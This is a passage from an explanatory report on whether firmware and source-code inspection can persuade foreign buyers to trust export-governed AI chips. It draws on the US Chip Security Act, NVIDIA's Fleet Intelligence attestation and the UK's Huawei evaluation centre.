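# Can outside inspection of firmware and source code persuade foreign buyers to trust AI chips?

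## What buyers of governed AI chips fear, and what an audit could examine

AI accelerators are processors that do most of the arithmetic in training and running AI models. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company NVIDIA. The United States restricts exports of advanced accelerators to China, but smugglers have moved chips there. Since 2025, members of Congress have wanted the law to require verification of where exported chips end up. A governed AI accelerator has a feature, declared by its vendor or required by a government, that verifies or restricts where or how people use the chip.

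Foreign buyers fear that a chip that can report its position to an American company might report other things too, and that anyone abroad who can restrict the chip might one day switch it off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip the company had cut down to comply with US export rules. According to the Reuters account in The Standard, American calls for location verification had prompted the regulator to ask whether NVIDIA's products contained backdoors that would let the US bypass the chips' security features. NVIDIA strongly denied that they did.

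People in this dispute use "backdoor" and "kill switch" loosely. A backdoor is a deliberately hidden way to gain access to a device or make it act against its owner's wishes. A kill switch lets someone other than the owner disable the device, and it may be hidden or declared. So a vendor could truthfully say its chips have no backdoor even if they have a kill switch that the manual describes.

One proposed remedy is to let outsiders examine the source code, firmware and hardware design. Some technology vendors already run transparency centres, where approved visitors may examine source code and documents under the vendor's rules. Such a visit can at most provide assurance, which is justified confidence, short of proof, that a product does what its vendor claims and nothing else that is harmful. The level of assurance depends partly on what the law will require of the chip and partly on which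 parts of it the inspector can see.

### The Chip Security Act

The main American proposal is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. It passed its first committee on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). By July lawmakers were moving to fold it, with two other export measures, into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress reliably passes. Chow (2026) reported China's protest in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

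Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first signalled support for the measures on 3 December 2026, according to a Politico report relayed in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). In *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Faisal (2026) writes that no other lawmaker still had to approve them and, citing Bloomberg, that the text of the defence package could come out within days. The Act was therefore close to passage but not yet law. The text had still not appeared on 4 December, so earlier drafts were the only guide to the Act's wording.

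The key term in those drafts is "chip security mechanism". US Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025) defined it in one line, as a software-, firmware- or hardware-enabled security mechanism or a physical one, which takes in almost anything. The Michigan congressman Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, kept that line when he offered the Act as an addition to the House defence bill in June, and he added examples:

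- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination;
- periodic attestations, from a US-headquartered company or another that the Commerce Secretary finds reliable, that it can account for every chip;
- ping-based location checks through a trusted landmark server, which exchanges signals with the chip.

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, counts about four options in the committee's version and interprets them as alternatives from which the Commerce Department would choose. Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) is consistent with that reading, as it summarizes the mechanisms as "potentially including" audits, legal attestations or location trackers. The choice matters a good deal to buyers because, of these three examples, only location tracking needs a technical function.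 Counting servers or signing a statement adds nothing to the chip. Huizenga's text would also let the department vary the mechanism by region and by party, so two buyers of the same model could face different requirements.

A clause in the same text addresses what buyers fear. Under it, nothing in the Act directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing makes a device work only inside approved territory). The same applies to mechanisms that would meaningfully undermine the chip's cybersecurity and to location checks that need physical changes to hardware. This is weaker than a ban, because the Act does not forbid kill switches.

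The requirements could also expand over time. The first would take effect within a year of enactment. Within two years, Commerce would have to study, among other things, ways to prevent unauthorised use of exported chips. It could then require "enhanced" mechanisms, giving priority to reducing confidentiality and cybersecurity risks. A cautious buyer would therefore ask what functions a chip could acquire later as well as what it has on delivery.

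For most of 2026, people argued over whether vendors could build the location check at all. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body that includes NVIDIA, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the Act, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him they could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Foster has nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for confirmation.

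### The layers of an accelerator

An inspector can examine five layers, from the silicon up to the software that reports to the vendor. Most of what runs on them exists both as source code, which programmers write and inspectors can read, and as a binary. A build process turns the source code into the binary, a machine-readable file that the device runs.

The circuits come first because everything else runs on them. A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to the circuits, which someone could make during design or at the factory. It could disable the chip using a counter that stops the clock after a set number of hours, or a small comparator triggered when one rare number passes along an internal connection. It could also spy by copying encryption keys to memory where ordinary software can fetch them later. The inspector would need the design files, including the layout the factory works from,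 and a way to check that the delivered chips match that layout, since a change made at the factory appears in no design file. This would be difficult for a chip with tens of billions of transistors.

When a chip powers on, it runs its boot code, which typically sits in memory that nobody can rewrite. This code contains the root of trust, the small part of a chip that checks everything loaded after it and that the owner has to take on trust. The check usually relies on code signing, in which the vendor adds a cryptographic signature to its firmware and the chip verifies the signature before running the firmware. A disabling function at this level could be a few instructions that halt the start-up unless they find an unexpired licence. A second, undisclosed signing key would be less conspicuous, and could let somebody other than the vendor get spying firmware past the check. An inspector would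 need the boot code as read out of a production chip, a list of every key the chip accepts, and the state of the one-time fuses that manufacturers use to lock settings such as debug access. If the boot code cannot be rewritten, a finding about it remains valid for every chip of the same revision.

Firmware is the low-level software that starts a chip and controls its functions, and the vendor usually supplies and signs it. It is probably the most convenient place for a kill switch, because the vendor can add one by update years after the sale. A kill switch could look like the ordinary code that accelerators use to slow themselves down. NVIDIA's *Data Collection Rationale* lists overheating and an external power brake among the events that cut a GPU's core clocks by half or more. An inspector who finds throttling code therefore has to work out every condition that can trigger it. Surveillance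 firmware would read a customer's data or model from the chip's memory and pass it to the host computer.

After reading the firmware's source, an inspector also needs to establish binary equivalence, which means showing that the binary in use can come from that source and explaining any differences. The cleanest way to do this is a reproducible build, a process that yields an identical binary whenever anyone uses the same source and tools. Both steps must be repeated for every update. Code signing keeps strangers' firmware off the chip, but it also means that a buyer who compiles a version with some unwanted function removed cannot install it without the vendor's signature.

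The driver sits above the firmware, runs on the host computer and sends work to the chip. It could refuse jobs after a failed licence check, or log which programs a customer runs and for how long. But because the driver runs on the owner's machine, the owner can watch its network traffic, disconnect it from the internet or hold back an update. Disconnecting it stops reports from leaving but does not stop a function set to trigger on a certain date. The inspector needs the driver's source code, part of which NVIDIA publishes, along with the closed components and a test machine on which to watch it all run.

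The top layer is management software, which collects information about the chips and sends it to the vendor or the operator. Some surveillance is its declared purpose, so the inspector looks for anything beyond that, either undocumented data fields or a channel that could carry commands back. The inspector can determine most of this from source code and captured traffic, but not what the vendor does with the data on its own servers.

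A clean audit result at any layer is reliable only if the layers beneath it are. For example, a driver gets the firmware's version number from the firmware itself, which could return a false one.

### Three questions for an audit

An audit of such a chip might try to answer any of three questions:

1. Is there an undeclared function?
2. Does the declared function do only what its vendor claims?
3. Who can trigger it?

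Buyers of an ordinary chip mainly need to know whether it hides an undeclared function. If the vendor says that the chip cannot be controlled remotely in any way, and buyers believe it, they have no need to ask about the scope or triggers of such control. With a governed chip, the vendor has disclosed a control function, such as a location check or a usage limit. Even buyers who are sure that the chip hides nothing still need to know what that function can do and who controls it.

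The three fears also call for different evidence. To look for an undeclared function, an auditor has to search the whole product for something that may not exist, with no clear point at which to stop. Checking a declared function against its description is a smaller job, provided that the description is precise enough to test. Establishing who can trigger the function is only partly a technical matter. An auditor may learn from the source code that a message signed with a certain key will shut the chip down, but not who keeps the key, or whether a court or a ministry could compel the keeper to use it.

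The Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993, is an early precedent. The government was open about its means of access, a key escrow system that let it obtain stored copies of the keys. NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* cites the episode as a warning. Researchers found flaws that would let malicious parties tamper with the system, and knowing that the government had access undermined users' confidence. An audit for undeclared functions would not have settled the dispute over that access, because the government had already declared it.

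### Fleet Intelligence, NVIDIA's monitoring service

The nearest thing to a governed AI chip on the market is an NVIDIA GPU running NVIDIA's own monitoring software. NVIDIA first presented the software as an opt-in service that customers would install themselves to monitor the health of their chips, and said it could not modify them. It is now called Fleet Intelligence and is free. A small program, the agent, runs on each server and streams readings to a cloud service that NVIDIA operates. NVIDIA publishes the agent's source code, and customers can save sample output to their own disks to see what the agent collects.

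According to NVIDIA's documentation, the data collected include the public and private internet addresses of each machine, the serial number of each GPU, driver and firmware versions, clock speeds, memory use and error counts. None of this is the customer's own data or models, but someone who tracked clock speeds and memory use over several months could probably tell when a customer was training a large model. NVIDIA also gathers what it calls anonymous signals about faults from across its installed base to predict failures.

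The service also performs remote attestation, in which a chip produces a signed report of the firmware it is running. According to NVIDIA, the agent obtains measurements from the GPU (in effect, fingerprints of its firmware and settings), signed with an on-device certificate backed by NVIDIA's root of trust. The agent sends them to an NVIDIA server, which compares them with reference values NVIDIA generates when it builds the firmware and returns a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on demand, and only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations.

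Passing the check is good evidence that nobody has altered NVIDIA's firmware since NVIDIA built it, but not evidence about what NVIDIA put in it. A buyer who runs the check locally still relies on NVIDIA. Intel, which offers a local verifier for NVIDIA GPUs, notes that the verifier depends on NVIDIA's service for the reference values and for confirmation that certificates remain valid. Whoever controls the reference values and that confirmation could make a sound chip fail. The chip would still work, but the failure would matter if a licence or a supply contract came to depend on passing.

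A server can estimate how far away a chip is by timing its reply. A signal in optical fibre covers roughly 200 kilometres in a millisecond and has to travel both ways, so a chip that replies within 5 milliseconds is at most about 500 kilometres away. Servers in several cities can each draw such a circle, and the chip must be where the circles overlap. Congestion and indirect cable routes lengthen the delay and widen the circles, but nothing can make the signal arrive early. To make a chip seem closer than it is, a smuggler would need something near the server that could answer in the chip's name, for instance a machine holding a stolen signing key.

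The NVIDIA official quoted by Reuters claimed only a rough location, comparable to what other internet services can provide. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology of about 20 miles at best. A signal covers that distance and back in a third of a millisecond. This precision is usually enough to identify a country, but not to reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres or show who is renting the chip. According to the same article, well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be somewhere permitted.

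NVIDIA maintains that its GPUs have no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors. It distinguishes optional software, which users consent to and control, from a control built into the chip, which it compares to a car dealer keeping a remote for the parking brake. The distinction is fair, and customers can largely test it for the agent. But it became harder to rely on when NVIDIA announced on 30 November 2026 that it would require Fleet Intelligence for neoclouds (companies that rent out GPU capacity) outside the United States. The stated purpose is to let customers verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency. The tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs.

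An executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois supplier with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that the firm would promise to install the tool if that helped win approval for shipments. But the published agent code does not cover the terms that matter most to a wary operator. NVIDIA has not said what happens to a company that declines, or whether the agency will receive location data outside audits.

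## Four views on whether inspection can restore trust

People argued about whether inspection could restore trust in mobile phone networks before they asked the same question about AI chips. In 2010 the British government set up a centre, paid for by the Chinese telecoms manufacturer Huawei, where specialists could examine the company's products. Ten years later, when operators were choosing suppliers for fifth-generation (5G) mobile networks, Britain still thought it could manage the risk of using Huawei, while Australia had decided it could not. Most of the arguments people now make about governed AI chips appear in that dispute. They fall into four broad views, although some people hold two at once.

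### Inspection can make the risk manageable

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, was the main holder of this view until mid-2020. "We've never 'trusted' Huawei," its technical director Ian Levy said in Express & Star's *Huawei risk can be mitigated, cyber security experts say* (2020). He added that the evaluation centre existed because the agency treated Huawei differently from other vendors.

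On this view, a buyer can reasonably use equipment that nobody has proved safe, as long as the buyer knows the defects and contains them. One reason is that no supplier deserves full trust. Conrad Prince and James Sullivan defend this claim in *The UK's New Way on Huawei*, a commentary from RUSI, a London defence think tank. They point out that Western companies also ship flawed products, and that hackers depend on such flaws far more than on where a product comes from. Long access to a vendor also gives a buyer useful knowledge. Ciaran Martin, then head of the NCSC, said in Brussels in 2019 that 15 years of dealings with Huawei had given the agency "a wealth of understanding of the company", the South China Morning Post reported. Finally, engineers can design a network to limit the damage from one bad product.

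Containment did much of the work. The advice that the NCSC (2020) gave to operators set these conditions, among others, for any "high risk vendor":

- none of its equipment in the core of the network, or in the systems that manage, monitor and secure it;
- at most 35 percent of any one type of equipment in the rest of a 5G network;
- no second high-risk vendor in the same network;
- none of its equipment in sensitive government networks, or near certain sites that matter to national security;
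- a risk mitigation strategy for that vendor, which the NCSC itself designs and oversees.

Only the last of these involves inspection. The agency wrote that nobody could effectively mitigate the risk without the restrictions, so its example does not support the claim that inspection alone is enough.

This makes the British case harder to apply to AI chips. A telecoms operator can keep a supplier it distrusts at the edge of its network, but an AI data centre has no less sensitive place for accelerators, because they do its most valuable work and handle the customer's models and data. The buyer could split its orders between vendors or disconnect the chips from the internet, though a kill switch on a timer would still work offline. Because these safeguards are weaker, the buyer would have to rely more on inspection than Britain did.

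Vendors have made a similar case, with more emphasis on equal treatment. In 2012 ZTE, another Chinese telecoms manufacturer, complained that a US congressional committee had looked "too narrowly on vendor locations not on equipment security". In its statement, which Converge Digest reproduced, ZTE asked for a single scheme of checks for every vendor, because Western vendors and their Chinese manufacturing partners supplied most American equipment. An article in Communications Today argued that governments should drop trust altogether and "proceed straight to verification", with independent experts reviewing source code. Brian Honan, an Irish security consultant with no equipment to sell, also wants buyers to assess every supplier. In PortSwigger's *Security concerns but no evidence of spying tied to Chinese vendor*, he calls it naive to think that only China might exploit its own manufacturers.

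Researchers who want governance features in AI chips take a related position. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe chips that could report their location, prove how much computation a training run used, or work only with a valid licence. In their proposal, external auditors would use these features mainly to check on AI developers, rather than to inspect the chip itself. The researchers accept that careless design could give governments a new means of surveillance, and they ask for limits on who sees the information and how it is used. But some of the benefits they list would alarm a foreign buyer, such as letting governments deactivate chips that turn up in export-controlled countries and letting vendors enforce their own terms of service. The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) says the governance mechanism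 itself should be "fully open source and auditable" so that all parties can trust it.

### Inspection cannot show that nothing is hidden

Simeon Gilding worked on 5G at the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to GCHQ. In The Strategist's *5G choices* (2020), he describes how a team there tried to write security controls that would stop a hostile state from getting into Australian networks through a vendor. The team produced pages of measures but concluded that they would not work. It also asked what it could do as an attacker if the law let it direct a 5G supplier, and decided that it could do a great deal, with little chance of being noticed, and could plausibly deny it if it were. This is an informed opinion, because such agencies break into networks as well as defend them, but Gilding gives no technical details, so outsiders cannot check it.

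The argument against relying on inspection goes roughly as follows:

1. Reviewers read one version of the code, and the vendor can replace it with the next update.
2. A first-rate intelligence agency can write malicious code that reviewers would probably miss, especially if it arrives in an urgent fix while the network is down.
3. When reviewers do find a flaw, they usually cannot tell whether somebody put it there on purpose.
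4. A clean review is therefore weak evidence that the product is harmless.

Gilding makes the first two points, writing that a customer "one update away from being owned" can take no confidence from a code review. The US government also made the point about deliberate flaws in its case against Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination*, which took effect in 2024, warned that Kaspersky's engineers could get around its data policies "by designing vulnerabilities into the source code". A flaw that lets an intruder in works equally well whether it is accidental or deliberate, and a vendor known for sloppy engineering, as Huawei was among its British reviewers, can plausibly explain a deliberate one as a mistake.

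A chip also has plenty of room to hide things. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a declared control in which thousands of small circuits spread across a chip would each check for an up-to-date authorisation and stop essential operations if they found none. Each circuit would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, less than one two-millionth of a chip with 80 billion. The paper adds that chip designers routinely build in ready-made blocks from other companies, so adding these circuits would be standard procedure. Small size and easy integration are advantages for a declared control, but they would discourage an inspector looking for an undeclared one, because someone hiding a kill switch might need only a single block.

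Inspection still has some value. Gilding describes cybersecurity as a matter of making attacks harder, and a review that catches crude implants does that. The NCSC could have accepted all three premises and still used Huawei's equipment, because it also relied on containment. Its main disagreement with Gilding was over whether containment would work. In 4G networks, operators keep the sensitive core physically and logically separate from the customer-facing edge. Gilding argues that this separation disappears in a mature 5G network, which runs everything in one cloud environment and moves sensitive functions to wherever they are most efficient. Prince and Sullivan, by contrast, find it "rather fanciful" that Huawei's limited role would have let China turn off British telecoms at will.

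### The problem is the state behind the vendor

Gilding worries mainly about the Chinese state's power to compel Huawei, not about hidden code, and writes, "My concerns are not about the company or the quality of its products." Under China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, the state could order Huawei to help its intelligence services, and Gilding does not think the company would refuse. Code inspection cannot detect an order that has not yet been given, so an honest company could pass every inspection this year and receive the order next year. On this view, even good inspectors are examining the wrong evidence, and a buyer should look instead at what the vendor's government can demand, what access the vendor has, and how that government has behaved.

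The US Commerce Department applied similar reasoning to Kaspersky. Its Bureau of Industry and Security first considered Russia's jurisdiction over the company. Kaspersky's founder and chief executive lives in Russia, a Russian company owns the software's intellectual property, and Russian law requires the firm to cooperate with the security service, the FSB. Kaspersky did not dispute that obligation, though it denied that it could deliberately obtain sensitive data on Americans. The decision did not depend on how well the software caught viruses. Kaspersky offered to change its American operations and staffing and to add technical safeguards. The department rejected all of these proposals, partly because employees in Russia would keep their access and partly because the company's leaders could rewrite its internal policies at any time.

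Two of the harms on the department's list require no malicious code. Kaspersky could withhold antivirus updates from chosen customers, or tell Russian hackers what it knew about the machines its software protects. A source code review could not rule these out, because the software would be working as designed. An AI chip vendor could do something similar by withholding a firmware fix, or by having its attestation service reject a sound chip.

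The same argument applies to American vendors. NVIDIA is under American jurisdiction, and the US government already restricts where it can sell its best chips. When China's internet regulator questioned NVIDIA about the H20, it was inferring what the chip might contain from what Washington might require. The Chip Security Act would make some of what the regulator feared a legal requirement.

Huawei's case also shows how far American law can reach. In May 2020 the United States extended its sanctions to suppliers anywhere in the world that used controlled American technology to make Huawei's products. In its analysis of the measure, the NCSC warned that a later one might stop Huawei from supporting equipment already in British networks. A legal order can therefore cut off a customer's spare parts and repairs without any kill switch. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington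 think tank CSIS, predicts that American oversight and embedded monitoring will push some governments and firms in Asia, the Middle East and Europe towards other suppliers. That could benefit companies in countries such as France or Israel whose chips are no better but seem "less politically encumbered".

Gilding limits the argument to states that do not share the buyer's interests. Without that limit it would exclude every vendor, since all of them answer to some government. The NCSC had also considered the danger that a state could compel a vendor. Its criteria for a high-risk vendor include the home state's influence over the company and that state's ability to mount cyber attacks, and it told operators not to assume that all such vendors were Chinese. It wrote that China could order Huawei to act against Britain, but in January 2020 it still advised that limited use of Huawei was acceptable.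 Both sides agreed that this could happen but disagreed about whether a buyer could limit the damage if it did.

### Trust should be made unnecessary

Others would redesign the product so that the buyer does not have to trust the vendor or an inspector. They disagree about how to do this, especially about whether the chip should have a control function.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which addresses international agreements on AI, proposes publishing the design so that everyone can inspect it, because "there may be no entity that all parties would trust" to look deeply into their AI programmes. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the general approach, in which a secure processor alongside the accelerator can save copies of the chip's memory or control which other chips it connects to. An enclosure might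 destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Buyers could learn from the published design what the secure processor is supposed to do, but they could not overrule it. If opening a chip destroys it, they would also find it hard to compare the chip with the published design unless they were willing to sacrifice a few.

Another option is to let the buyer hold the keys that authorise firmware and shutdowns. If the buyer held the only copy, nobody abroad could use those keys to change or disable the chip. The drawback for a government that wants a location check is that a buyer who can sign new firmware could sign a version without the check.

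NVIDIA would leave the control out. It argues that a control in the hardware would be a single point of failure and "a permanent flaw beyond user control", and that hostile actors will exploit it. It cites Spectre and Meltdown, two processor vulnerabilities that governments and industry rushed to fix, to argue that deliberately building in a new one would make no sense. NVIDIA does not object to outside checks as such, and lists "independent validation" among the things that good security requires.

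Supporters of the Chip Security Act reply that NVIDIA is criticizing something the bill does not contain. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* says the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches, but the relevant clause is not a ban.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* offers a more technical reply. It proposes thousands of separate circuits that each check for authorisation, so an attacker would have to defeat every one without damaging the chip. That is a good defence against a smuggler trying to unlock a stolen chip. But a foreign buyer is worried about whoever issues the authorisations, and that party could still stop the chip however many circuits it has.

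Even if chips ship without the control, as NVIDIA wants, a buyer still has to believe that it is absent. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, from the blockchain research company Flashbots, describes what checking a chip would involve. Someone has to establish whether the keys embedded in the chip are trustworthy, obtain a reliable blueprint, and compare the physical chip with it. Most users would leave this to a specialist, and would then need a reason to trust the specialist.

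### The factual questions behind the dispute

Part of the disagreement is political, and a government can't learn by experiment which states share its interests. But four of the disputed questions are factual.

**Is the inspected code the code that runs?** Levy told the New Statesman (2019) that the NCSC's test was binary equivalence, meaning that Huawei's source code must compile to the same binaries that run in British networks. If inspectors can reliably check this for every update, Gilding's point about updates is much weaker. Otherwise, a clean review applies only to the code inspectors were given, and the buyer has to depend on containment.

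**Can inspectors find a function that someone meant to hide?** They may succeed some of the time. Even a modest chance of exposure might deter a vendor with customers around the world, but a government preparing for war might accept a high one. The value of inspection therefore depends on how often inspectors succeed, what access they have, and how capable their opponent is.

Publishing firmware and source code opens them to people the vendor would never invite to a closed review, including the buyer's own experts. Publication improves on a closed review only if some of these people actually read the code and can match it to the chip the buyer bought.

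**Do buyers act on the results?** If inspection makes risk manageable, buyers should use a product more widely after good findings and restrict it more tightly after bad ones. If buyers care only about the state behind the vendor, they should buy according to alliances, whatever inspectors report. Britain's decision in July 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks does not clearly fit either pattern. The NCSC's stated reason was that American sanctions would force Huawei to redesign its products with unfamiliar parts and tools, which might make it impossible to gain confidence in them. Prince and Sullivan accept that explanation and see no new judgement about China's intentions in it, though they note that British opinion of China had fallen considerably in the preceding months.

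## The UK's Huawei evaluation centre: how it worked and what it found

Some of the most detailed public evidence on these questions comes from the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC), which opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. Its staff read Huawei's source code, analysed the binaries and attacked the equipment in a laboratory, so that officials and telecoms operators would know what was in British networks. A supervisory board published seven annual reports, covering 2014 to 2020. The board criticised Huawei severely in the later reports, and its members agreed the text unanimously even though several worked for Huawei.

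### Inspectors on the vendor's payroll

Huawei came to prominence in Britain in 2004, when it won work on a major network upgrade for BT, the former state telephone monopoly. It later supplied Vodafone, EE, O2 and others. Under a 2010 agreement with the government, Huawei owned the evaluation centre, paid for all of it and employed its staff. But the staff's main obligation was to meet GCHQ's requirements, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015*. GCHQ sponsored their security clearances, generally at the Developed Vetting level, which members of the intelligence services must also hold. Andy Hopkins, who ran the centre in its early years, had spent 40 years at GCHQ before he joined Huawei.

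The board's *Annual Report 2016* (2016) describes two kinds of test that the centre ran. In a product evaluation, staff examined one device on its own, largely with automated tools. In a solution evaluation, they recreated part of an operator's network, using the operator's real settings where possible, and looked for ways to attack it. Solution evaluations took much longer, and the centre aimed for about four a year. GCHQ, the operators and the centre chose the products together, ranking equipment by how likely an attack was and how much damage it could do. The target was to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years.

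From 2012 the centre, whose staff Huawei paid, sent its results to the government, the affected operators and Huawei's headquarters at the same time. But if a flaw was serious enough to matter nationally, the centre could withhold the details from Huawei while British operators protected themselves. It did so in 2019, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020).

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies, was still unhappy with the arrangement in its report *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013). It had assumed that Huawei only funded the centre and that GCHQ ran it. The committee wrote that a "self-policing arrangement" was highly unlikely to provide the necessary assurance, "or to be seen to be providing" it (quoted in the government's reply, UK Government, 2013). It wanted GCHQ to employ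 the staff or, failing that, stronger oversight and more government involvement in choosing staff.

Kim Darroch, the National Security Adviser, reviewed the centre later that year. In his report, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), he accepted that Huawei's role as employer appeared to create conflicts of interest. He still recommended keeping this arrangement because he thought it was the best way to preserve complete access to Huawei's products, code and engineers. Huawei had non-disclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers, which would complicate access for anyone outside the company. Darroch also worried that taxpayers might become liable for commercial losses if GCHQ placed itself between Huawei and its customers. AI chips also contain other companies' designs, so the problem with supplier agreements applies to them too.

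His main argument looks weaker in hindsight. The board acknowledged in its *Annual Report 2018* (2018) that Huawei's headquarters had for years been sending the centre only a subset of its source code. It later explained that a delivery team in China had been extracting the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei sent all the packages again by December 2017, three months ahead of the deadline, and the centre found that every new package contained more code than before. Huawei may have been innocently trying to send only what seemed relevant. But employing the inspectors inside Huawei had not given them the complete access that was supposed to justify the arrangement.

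### The board and the auditors

Darroch did accept the committee's demand for stronger oversight. He recommended that GCHQ lead the appointment of the centre's senior staff and that a new board supervise its work. The board began in early 2014 under Ciaran Martin, GCHQ's director general for cyber security, who later headed the NCSC. The deputy chair was Ryan Ding, an executive director of Huawei. Other seats went to government departments, BT, Vodafone and more Huawei managers, including the head of the centre. The board worked by consensus, but GCHQ had the final say if members disagreed.

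Each year the board also commissioned the accounting firm Ernst & Young to check whether Huawei's headquarters could improperly influence the centre. The British government paid for these audits, and the auditors held security clearances. They examined the centre's budget, hiring, purchasing, choice of products and reporting, and how well the rest of Huawei cooperated. They reported no major concerns in the years for which the board described their findings in detail, but they found some lapses. In the first audit they found that Huawei's British management had been setting bonuses for the centre's staff and telling the centre's managers only afterwards. In 2019 they found three cases in which Huawei had received a report before the NCSC or the operators formally did, all concerning flaws that the centre rated as low impact.

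The audits were narrower than their prominence in the reports might suggest. The board agreed that Ernst & Young would not assess:

- whether this model of governance was appropriate in the first place;
- the centre's technical ability, the competence of individual staff or the quality of their testing;
- physical access to the centre, or access to its computer systems.

The auditors could not settle Parliament's objection to Huawei owning the centre, because ownership was outside their mandate. The NCSC assessed the technical work and repeatedly called the staff world class. It was well qualified to judge them, but it had also designed the policy that depended on their work. Anyone outside the British government had to rely on the NCSC's judgment of the inspection's quality.

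### Thousands of unsafe choices

The centre grew from 25 staff in 2014 to 38 at the end of 2018, while its product evaluations rose from five to 39. Its staff also wrote tools to search Huawei's code automatically. In 2018 they reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British operators, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019). Many were serious, and many were also elementary, such as default passwords, weak cryptography, and programs that an attacker could crash with a malformed message.

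The number of flaws found rose significantly again in 2019, when the centre completed 42 product evaluations. The NCSC attributed the increase to better inspection and a few badly written components, not to Huawei's products getting worse. Because a count of flaws depends on how hard people look, it is a poor way to compare an inspected vendor with an uninspected one. The board's remit covered only Huawei, and its reports contain no equivalent figures for rival suppliers.

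To find out whether Huawei was improving, the centre compared two major releases of the software for a 4G base station, the equipment that exchanges radio signals with phones. Part of the comparison covered OpenSSL, a free, widely used library for encrypting network connections. Ideally engineers keep one current copy, so that they can fix a flaw in one place. The earlier release had 70 full copies of four different versions, and another 304 partial copies. The later release was a real improvement, with six full and 17 partial copies, but it still appeared to contain code with ten publicly known OpenSSL vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006.

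The centre also checked how the base station handled memory. When a program copies data without checking that it fits in the space available, it can overwrite the adjacent memory, and attackers use this to take control of devices. Huawei's own coding rules therefore called for safe functions, which take the size of the space as an extra input. The centre found over 5,000 direct uses of safe memory-copying functions and over 600 of unsafe ones on a circuit board that processes messages from untrusted sources. For functions that copy text, about 22 percent of the uses were of unsafe versions.

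More troublingly, some of Huawei's programmers had used macros, which replace one piece of code with another before compilation, to turn calls to a safe function into calls to an unsafe one, discarding the size limit. Anyone reading the main code would see the safe function's name, but the device would run the unsafe version. The board wrote that this made a code auditor's job "exceptionally hard". It suspected that some developers "may be actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it".

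This is modest evidence that inspectors can find something a programmer has disguised. The centre had the source code, the binary and its own search tools, and it caught the substitution. But the disguise was crude. The most likely motive was to appear to follow an internal rule, and programmers trying to satisfy a company checklist take much less care than an intelligence service would if it expected GCHQ to read the code.

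In 2019, Huawei repaired critical vulnerabilities that the centre had found in its fixed-access equipment, which connects customers' lines to the network. Operators had to take what the board called extraordinary action to limit the risk. Huawei patched the flaws on time, but its engineers also added a command that disabled other layers of protection. The NCSC blamed Huawei's poor repair process and saw "a complete lack of security awareness", though a suspicious customer might reasonably have called the command a backdoor. The NCSC's staff could tell from the code what the command did, but they had to infer the motive from their wider experience of Huawei's engineering.

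The NCSC made a similar judgement about the defects as a whole, stating in both the 2019 and 2020 reports that it did not believe they were the result of Chinese state interference. It saw them as basic engineering failures that many kinds of attacker could exploit. In 2020 it added that, to the best of its knowledge, nobody had exploited that year's set of vulnerabilities in Britain. This is good evidence that British inspectors had not caught Huawei planting backdoors, but much weaker evidence that there were none, because the NCSC was commenting only on the defects that the centre had found.

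Inspection did lead to repairs. One long-running problem was an old third-party operating system that ran every process in a single shared memory space, so a flaw in one process could expose all the others. The supplier was due to end mainstream support in 2020, but Huawei's products would remain in use for years after that. Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced 17 percent of the affected circuit boards by the end of 2019, and another 35 percent in 2020. A further 23 percent reached the end of their supported life that year, which left a quarter still to fix. The oversight board also reported that Huawei had effectively repaired all the vulnerabilities the centre reported in 2020.

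Changing how Huawei wrote software proved harder. In 2018 the company promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering. The board noted that Huawei had made similarly strong commitments since 2012 without discernible improvement. It called the $2 billion a proposed budget for activities Huawei had not yet specified. After another two years of inspection, the board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) found no overall improvement in software quality during 2020.

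### Eight years to match the code

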